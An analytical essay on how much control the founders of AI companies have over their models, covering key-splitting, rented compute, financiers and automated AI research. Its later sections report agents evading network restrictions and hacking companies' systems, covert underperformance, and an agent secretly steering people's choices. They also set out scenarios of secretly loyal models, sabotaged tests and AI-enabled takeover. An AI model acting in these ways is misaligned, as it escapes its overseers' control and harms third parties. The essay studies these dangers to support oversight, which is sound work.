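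xAI's own statements are the only account of who made the changes and why, and outsiders can't verify them. If they are accurate, an employee with the right account twice changed what Grok told the public, with no authority from anyone. The remedies are uneven. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders to spot a change afterwards, but only in the text that xAI chooses to publish. It would not reveal a change to the filters, or one that engineers had made by retraining the model. An enforced review would prevent more, provided that nobody could switch it off.

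### Two-person approval and split access

Under two-person approval, the computer system rejects a sensitive command until a second authorised person confirms it. An engineer could request a change to Grok's instructions but could not make it alone. At Alphabet, an engineer who might otherwise act on an informal request from Brin would first have to convince a colleague.

Split access requires several people to cooperate before the stored weights can be used. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key into *n* pieces, so that any *k* pieces can rebuild it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. To block a use of the weights, *n* − *k* + 1 holders have to refuse. If there are five pieces and any three can rebuild the key, three holders have to refuse.

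Suppose someone with no authority asks five key holders to help copy the weights, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. Then suppose the chief executive asks, and each has a 70% chance.

| Pieces needed, out of five | Chance that the unauthorised person succeeds | Chance that the chief executive succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
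| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

These percentages are invented, and real key holders would probably talk to each other. Still, requiring three of the five pieces almost always stops the unauthorised person and seldom stops the chief executive. Requiring all five would usually stop him too, but then one lost piece or absent key holder would lock the company out of its own model.

A chief executive can also replace the people who refuse. If each newcomer has the same 70% chance of agreeing, he would have to replace only about two people on average to get all five pieces. But somebody would have to issue pieces to the newcomers. If one administrator can do that alone, the chief executive needs only that administrator's cooperation. If the existing holders have to consent, they could shut him out for as long as they stayed united, and he would have to look for an unprotected copy or train another model.

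Unprotected copies of the weights exist because chips need usable weights to run a model. Anyone who can read the memory of the machines that run the model for users could get around the split key. Companies can slow this kind of theft by limiting how fast data can leave the building. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte would take about 28 hours.

A company could also give a piece of the key to an outside evaluator, whom the chief executive couldn't dismiss. Meta would have to sign a contract for this while Zuckerberg was willing, and the engineers who maintain the system would have to leave the arrangement in place afterwards.

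Approval rules can also do harm when speed matters. If withdrawing a model takes three signatures, a dangerous model stays online until the third person signs. It would be safer to let any one of several people stop a model, and to require several to restart it or publish its weights.

### Owned and rented computing

SpaceX designs its own data centres and owns or leases the buildings and chips in them. Its capacity was 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. It also rents some computing from cloud companies under multi-year contracts, which it must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity.

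SpaceX has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and buys each batch with a separate purchase order. It has warned investors that suppliers may raise prices at short notice, delay deliveries or favour other customers, some of which are its competitors. A supplier that refused further orders could slow the next Grok model, but the chips SpaceX already has would keep working.

Musk's SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting capacity to rival developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, rather than from its own models, according to Sriram (2026) in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Under the terms SpaceX agreed with Anthropic in May, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

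The deal has since grown. Payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic can give 90 days' notice only after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. A shareholder who controls SpaceX therefore has some influence over Claude, though he has no votes at Anthropic. He couldn't tell Anthropic how to train Claude, but he could make Anthropic look for other machines. His staff could also disconnect the machines without notice, leaving Anthropic to sue.

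Alphabet is better placed than most AI companies to keep its models running, because Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and rents out capacity itself. In June it nevertheless agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips. Analysts disagree about whether those chips were already installed when the companies signed. robonomics counts them as part of COLOSSUS II's current capacity. capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, infers from the October start that SpaceX still had to install them, and notes that Google could cancel or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed a September deadline. In either case, losing these chips would shrink Google's capacity without stopping Gemini, because Google also has its own.

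Meta rents on a much larger scale. It told investors in July that it expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Meta, 2026), much of it for its own data centres and servers. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said much of the money is for capacity that won't come online until 2027 or later, so Meta has signed cloud deals to get more this year (Computer Weekly, 2026).

At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, with terms of up to 30 years, according to a note in its quarterly report, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). It had another $237.67 billion of non-cancellable commitments, mostly for rented cloud capacity and for servers, data centres and other hardware. Three months later the figures had risen to about $279 billion and $349.31 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026), and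 in July Meta signed about $68 billion of further leases.

These contracts oblige Meta to pay, but they don't guarantee it uninterrupted service. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer who doesn't pay, breaks the terms of use or endangers the provider's systems. Some providers also build competing models. A provider would normally have no contractual right to stop Meta from releasing a model, and Meta could move its weights elsewhere if it could find free chips. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2023, when Microsoft ran the data centres it used and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

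Lenders have less direct control over the machines. SpaceX had borrowed $29.1 billion by the end of March, including a $20 billion bridge loan that it expected to replace with other financing. The lenders could demand early repayment if the company broke the terms, one of which limits its debt to 3.75 times a measure of its earnings. But the loan is unsecured, so they have no direct claim on the chips. Joining SpaceX made xAI less dependent on its lenders, because SpaceX used part of the loan to repay notes that xAI had issued before the merger. Those notes were secured on assets and carried 12.5% interest, while the new loan cost about 4.6%.

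### Founders who needed other people's money

A founder with voting control may still give way to the people who finance the company. Adam Neumann, co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, held a majority of its votes in 2019 and could have dismissed the board. When WeWork filed for a public offering that August, his high-vote shares carried twenty votes each. Investors disliked the company's losses and his power, and the valuation under discussion fell from $47 billion to less than $15 billion.

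WeWork needed the offering because it was spending far more than it earned, and banks had agreed to lend it $6 billion only if the share sale raised at least $3 billion. SoftBank, its largest outside investor, and several directors pressed Neumann to leave. He resigned as chief executive on 24 September and agreed to reduce his voting power to three votes a share. In October, with WeWork weeks from running out of cash, SoftBank agreed to a rescue. Neumann left the board, and SoftBank offered to buy up to $970 million of his stock.

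Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive on 20 June 2017 after five investors demanded it in a letter. They held roughly 40% of the votes, too few to remove him by themselves. Kalanick had only about 16%, according to a later lawsuit by Benchmark, one of the five, but he had allies with high-vote stock. Uber had billions of dollars in the bank and could have operated for some time without new money. He said he was stepping aside to spare the company another fight.

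In September 2017 he used rights he still held under an earlier agreement to appoint two directors without consulting the rest of the board. Uber ended its high-vote stock only after SoftBank agreed to invest, in a deal that closed in January 2018.

WeWork is the clearer case of dependence on money. It needed cash within weeks, and its office leases made it hard to cut spending. Its board had an alternative to SoftBank's rescue, a debt package of about $5 billion from JPMorgan, but either would have left the company relying on outside money. Kalanick yielded to scandal, investor pressure and exhaustion, so money was only part of the reason.

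SpaceX spends enough to need outside money too. AI took $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) reports net cash of $51.0 billion and a cash outflow of $10.0 billion for the quarter, and forecasts that SpaceX will need more money within six months. At that rate the net cash would last five quarters, or two at most if capital spending rises to the planned $35 billion to $40 billion a quarter and nothing else changes.

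But Musk would be negotiating from a far stronger position than Neumann. SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion in the quarter, it can sell one-vote shares to the public without endangering his majority, and it told investors in June that it could reduce spending on data centres if demand grew more slowly. Hargreaves Lansdown thinks SpaceX could finance itself by 2028, on an optimistic view.

SpaceX depends more on its tenants than on its lenders. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX builds expensive data centres but lets its biggest tenant leave on short notice, much as WeWork got into trouble by taking long leases and renting out the space on short ones. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably replace Anthropic quickly. In a slump, Musk would have more idle chips available for Grok but less money to run them.

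Meta's leases look more like WeWork's, since they run for up to 30 years and about $135 billion of its other commitments fall due by the end of 2027. Unlike WeWork, Meta has an advertising business that pays for most of this. Its shares fell 10% in July 2026 as the spending reduced its free cash flow, the money left after investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*). A lower share price means employees give up less by leaving and makes raising money more expensive, but it doesn't give investors more votes. Zuckerberg would probably have to yield only if advertising revenue fell sharply while the commitments were still due.

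Alphabet's investors have little leverage of this kind, and the stock the company sold them in June barely changed the founders' share of the votes.

Even if a financier gained influence over one of these founders, the models might not become any safer. The investors in WeWork and Uber wanted to protect their money, and in both cases that meant changing the chief executive. A lender worried about repayment would be more likely to press a company to release a model that could earn revenue than to withhold it, unless the release looked likely to bring lawsuits or a government ban.

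## What changes when AI agents do the employees' work

A chief executive who can't find enough willing engineers might give the order to AI agents instead. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although people still decide what to train and what to release. If agents took over the rest of the work, a founder with a majority of the votes would need far fewer people to cooperate, but he would have to rely on the agents to do what he wanted.

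### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detailed figures. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. At level AL0 the AI does none of a task. At AL3 it does large parts under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At AL5 it does everything with no person involved.

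Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5, so people were still directing Claude closely on about two-thirds of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor. The company hasn't reached that point and doesn't regard it as inevitable.

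Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so it may undercount work that leaves few written traces, such as deciding over lunch to drop an experiment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky.

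*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that by November Claude was writing over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Google has put the share of its new code that AI writes at 75%. But an agent can easily produce a lot of code that nobody much needs. For that reason, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive as they would be without it.

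OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. The total includes agents that other agents started.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, raised the figure to 5.7, but the two numbers may not be comparable. Pistillo and colleagues describe the new one as agent-workdays per workday of human labour, while Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes it as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days in seven, the figure comparable to 3.1 is about 8. Under either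 definition, the figure measures how long agents run, which can include time spent on tasks they fail.

Success rates are more useful. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar, Infobae and a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

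| Work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

An owner whose staff walked out would most need agents for the work at the bottom of the table. Agents can usually watch a training run but usually fail to launch one without help. Still, OpenAI's researchers already value them highly. When the company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to the Russian article. The question was hypothetical, so the respondents did not have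 to give anything up.

People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every core idea. On GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

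Agents have also spread outside the research teams. By June 2026, median agent use in OpenAI's legal department was 13 times its November 2025 level, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Lawyers are among the people who can delay a release, and agents may already be drafting some of their advice.

Outsiders know much less about Meta and SpaceX, which have no public equivalent of Anthropic's index. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could produce the same index from its own data, so Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk could each commission one. Without a public index, outsiders cannot tell how many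 engineers either man still needs to carry out an order about Muse or Grok.

### An owner who needs fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has always limited what a leader can do. If AI systems could do these jobs better than people, a leader could replace everyone who might refuse with systems that obey only him. Davidson et al. call this obedience singular loyalty.

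They also estimate how large such a workforce might be. By 2030 the largest AI company could have computers that perform about 10²³ operations a second, and estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, those computers could run between a million and ten billion copies at human speed. No one knows when AI will reach that efficiency. Even a million copies would be more than ten times the number of people who work at Meta, and they could work day and night.

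Davidson and colleagues stress that seizing a state would take AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. A controlling shareholder who wants to command his company's models has an easier task, because he already has the legal authority and the computers. He needs agents only for the work that his employees won't do, so their argument would probably apply to a company well before it applied to a country.

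The invented company has 1,000 skilled employees and needs 400 of them to train a model. If agents did nine-tenths of that work, 40 people would be enough, and 961 would have to refuse to stop the run. In the threshold model, agents also make each employee easier to replace, so a refusal is less likely to spread.

Replacing employees with AI could make even lawful orders easier to carry out. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would reduce productivity. An engineer who objects to a lawful order from Zuckerberg can at least resign, whereas the system in this scenario would carry it out.

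Automation would help whoever has the legal authority, and that isn't always the founder. OpenAI's directors gave in to Sam Altman's supporters in 2023 because they couldn't run the company without its staff. If agents could have done the staff's work, the directors might have ignored the employees' threat to quit. A Meta board that dismissed Zuckerberg would also have less to fear from a walkout in his support, though he could still use his votes against the directors.

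At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would gain less at first, since Sundar Pichai's managers decide what the agents work on. But an engineer who gets a surprising request from Brin may mention it to a colleague, while an agent may just carry it out if his account has permission. If an administrator gave the founders' accounts broad permissions, Page and Brin could have agents work on a Gemini model without any manager hearing of it.

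There is reason to doubt that an owner could do this soon. Agents at OpenAI still fail at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. An owner who had lost his experts might therefore not notice that a training run was going wrong. But the success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so this objection may not last.

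The employees who remain could also become harder to do without. AI research can move only as fast as its slowest step, and Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If only 40 people could give the approvals that agents were waiting for, ten of them could stop a great deal of work by refusing. They would also know each other, which would make it easier to refuse together. But the owner could choose 40 people much more carefully than 400, and pay them more. Their power would also end once the owner let agents give the approvals.

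A founder's rivals would have agents too. Directors could use them to examine what the company was doing, and other developers could use them to keep pace with its research. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent parties. But a company can have a legitimate reason to restrict access. In August, after preliminary signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. Such a restriction reduces the risk of theft or misuse, but it also lets fewer employees see what the people with access are doing.

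### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve all its users while working for one person's interests. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a human spy. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have agents train the next model to be loyal to him. That model would help build its successor, and so on, until customers such as the military were using systems with the same secret loyalty. The first step is the hardest, because other models or human developers might notice it. After that, the loyal models would be doing the development work and could help hide the loyalty.

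A controlling shareholder can already give orders openly, but he could still gain from a model secretly loyal to him, because he can lose the shares and posts that give him power. Page and Brin would lose their joint majority by selling less than a tenth of their high-vote stock. A model loyal to Brin personally would stay loyal after he had sold, and it would serve him wherever anyone used it, including in companies where he had no votes. At a Delaware company, the other shareholders could challenge this in court as a benefit they don't share, but they would have to find out about it first.

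A model can favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. According to xAI, the model identified itself as xAI's and looked up what the company or Musk had said so that its answers would agree with theirs. xAI changed the prompts. Users caught the behaviour because they could see the searches, and they would have had no such clue if the model's loyalty had been hidden.

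In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Developers could train models to deceive users, but this took a lot of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect methods for hiding and detecting secret loyalties to improve, and they worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its training data.

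Outside evaluators with good access would help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems comparable to that of its own employees. They would be more useful at SpaceX, since Anthropic has no controlling shareholder and is therefore one of the companies where this danger is smallest.

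An owner who wanted a secretly loyal model would also need a reliable way to make a model loyal to anyone. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will pursue the goals they give it, and a hidden goal is harder to test than an open one. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup using AI might succeed at first, and that the systems might then take power for themselves.

### An owner who loses command to the agents

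Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to agents, until no person directs, does, reviews or authorises it. They think companies have nearly finished handing over the work and are quickly handing over the review. The handover of decisions is the least advanced. OpenAI says people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

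The danger, in their account, is that a company hands part of its research to an agent without realising that the agent's goals differ from its own. The agent could then influence the training of the next model and sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem. If each successor inherited the same goals and was more capable, each generation would be harder to correct. The agent could do this without refusing an order. For example, an agent that allocates chips could quietly reduce the share used for safety work. In a sample week in July 2026, that share was about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, according to Mint.

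Anthropic's figures illustrate how little of agents' work people can check. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged around 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the flagging rate that the platform produces 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read no more than about one in a million.

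Apollo Research's headline claim, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, refers to dedicated safety review. Apollo also tests the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be inclined to think that companies need more outside testing. The researcher who gave an agent a task usually looks at the result, but someone checking whether code works may not notice that it also does something else. In an emergency that produced 5,000 flags, safety reviewers who got through 50 a week would need almost two years to check them all, though any company would presumably bring in more people.

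A person's approval may not mean much either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 article by the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. They also cite a recent trial at Anthropic in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Some of those people would presumably have chosen the same option unaided.

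Musk also runs SpaceX and Tesla, so he can't read much of the work on Grok himself. If agents wrote the code, tested the model and summarised the tests for him, he would have all the formal authority over a release but very little real authority. This already happens to some extent with human employees, but they disagree with one another, and one of them may tell him that a report is wrong. Copies of a single model are more likely to make the same mistakes or have the same goals.

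Employees who refuse an order usually let their employer know, but an AI agent might appear to comply while deliberately doing the work badly. OpenAI has published a report on covert underperformance in safety research, one of a series on misbehaviour by its models. An owner who replaced his whole staff with agents to avoid open refusal could end up with covert refusal that he can't detect.

He would still have some advantages over his agents. If he knew that something was wrong and still had employees at a data centre, they could cut its power. Agents also seem to do what people ask most of the time. The low rate of blocked actions at Anthropic is consistent with this, although a monitor can block only what it detects.

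### What agents did without permission in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI deleted the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but they built another within days of the tests restarting.

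On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After it added restrictions on Astra on 7 August, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers obeyed the restrictions but moved most of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of training fell little.

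OpenAI caught a later case much faster. In September an agent in a training run got past network limits and reached a chatbot outside the company. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

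After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases it hadn't known about, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Pistillo and colleagues also cite a September 2026 Reuters article about a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had hacked three companies, and a BBC article in which Meta says its AI hacked another company. The votes of Page, Brin and Zuckerberg did not protect them against this, because shareholders can't overrule something they don't know about. In each of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, and any delay came mostly before it understood.

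In late September, Reuters, citing another Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. OpenAI's managers withheld it without a shareholder vote or a court order, and seven weeks later they released GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving a release doesn't in itself stop a company from using the model internally, and most of the year's incidents began with internal use.

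### Whom models should obey

Some developers publish rules for their models' behaviour and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, and the September 2025 version ranks instructions by their source. Rules in the document come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and instructions from users. At the bottom are default guidelines, which users can change. An executive who typed an order into ChatGPT would therefore have only a user's authority. No message, even one from OpenAI, can override the rules at the top. The model must not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, or treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal.

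Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, generally gives most trust to Anthropic, less to businesses that use Claude in their products and less again to users. But it tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues, and the constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a person seizing power has historically needed. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider how the person acquired it, whether anyone can hold them to account, and how openly they are acting.

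The constitution also covers cases where thieves have taken the weights or someone at Anthropic is training Claude without authorisation. Claude should then stop helping, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

The other developers publish less on this question. xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions, and Google has policy guidelines for its Gemini app, mostly about harmful content. Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules in August 2025, which also covered what a chatbot may say. By the end of that year, none of the three had published a general account of whom its models should obey if people inside the company gave conflicting orders. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code for its models in September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown,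 expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

### Whether the rules restrain the person who can rewrite them

Anthropic's constitution leaves disagreements inside the company to its official decision-making processes. If SpaceX adopted the constitution for Grok, changing only the company's name, Musk would usually have the final say in those processes. Grok might refuse an engineer who acted behind Musk's back, but it would have little reason to refuse Musk.

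Anthropic's rule that its models should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power would also affect few of the orders that normally pass down this chain. A chief executive who tells his staff to train a larger model, or to release one before the safety team is satisfied, is using power that company law gives him. A model that followed the rule would probably help him. The rule is meant for extreme cases, such as an attempt to overthrow a government.

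Even in those cases, an owner could change the rule and have people or agents retrain the model to follow the new version, which is far less work than training a model from scratch. He may not even need to retrain it, because developers commonly keep versions of their models for testing that lack the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, not some that it trains for specialised uses. Davidson and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using such versions without authorisation.

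The rule against resisting correction makes a model easier to retrain for any purpose. A model that fought all retraining might stop an owner who wanted to corrupt it, but it would also stop engineers trying to fix a dangerous fault. After the incidents of 2026, few developers would accept that risk. So Claude may refuse to help with a takeover, but under its own rules it wouldn't resist engineers who retrained it to help with the next one. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that models should never resist shutdown, but point out that somebody still has to decide when to shut them down.

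The rules could still obstruct an owner if agents did the retraining. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI research agents to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. An owner whose agents refused would need human engineers, who could also refuse or report him. This would work only if the company adopted the rule before automating most of its research and the owner could not access versions of the agents without safeguards.

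Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They argue that one person could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others are harder to remove once a company has argued for them convincingly and made them work. They also think a leader might never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity came up. This hope seems reasonable for a founder who drifts towards taking more power, but less so for somebody who has already decided to take it.

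Outsiders can test whether a public model follows its published rules, as users did with Grok. But they need the company to give them access to a model it uses only internally, and the agents that build the next model are often internal.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they will never leave to agents, such as starting a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for certain decisions but hasn't specified which. A list like this would stop an agent from releasing a model by itself. At SpaceX, though, Musk could give every required approval himself.

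## How long each step takes compared with a rapid takeoff

Replacing the directors of a listed company usually takes at least a few weeks, and a lawsuit can take months. The delay matters more if the company does a lot of AI research in the meantime. By November 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and some forecasters expected much faster improvement in 2027.

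### How fast research was moving in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this speed. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and interviewing employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

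The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

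The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

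METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Employees told METR they mostly use the models as assistants. In informal Slack polls, they said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave the poll answers little weight, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

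The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers only work that is easy to check. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. But METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Forecasts of a takeoff

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and others, uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a rapid takeoff. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

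In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how large such an explosion would be if it came from better software alone, without more chips. They start from the point where AI can do all the work of AI research. The outcome then depends on how much the AI speeds up research at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in a year at about 20%. These estimates are judgements about quantities that nobody has measured well, and they don't cover when AI will be able to do all the research.

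The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than do without it (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The same forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August made only slight changes.

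METR's report then sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (They probably took 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

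The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they adjust it to match METR's estimate, and a later date when they also assume a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

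These methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. The group also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Why the speed-up might not sustain itself

A company can do research twice as fast without being on course for tenfold speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms, but each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress keeps accelerating if

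(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With made-up values of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, their product is 0.84, so the growth rate would gradually fall.

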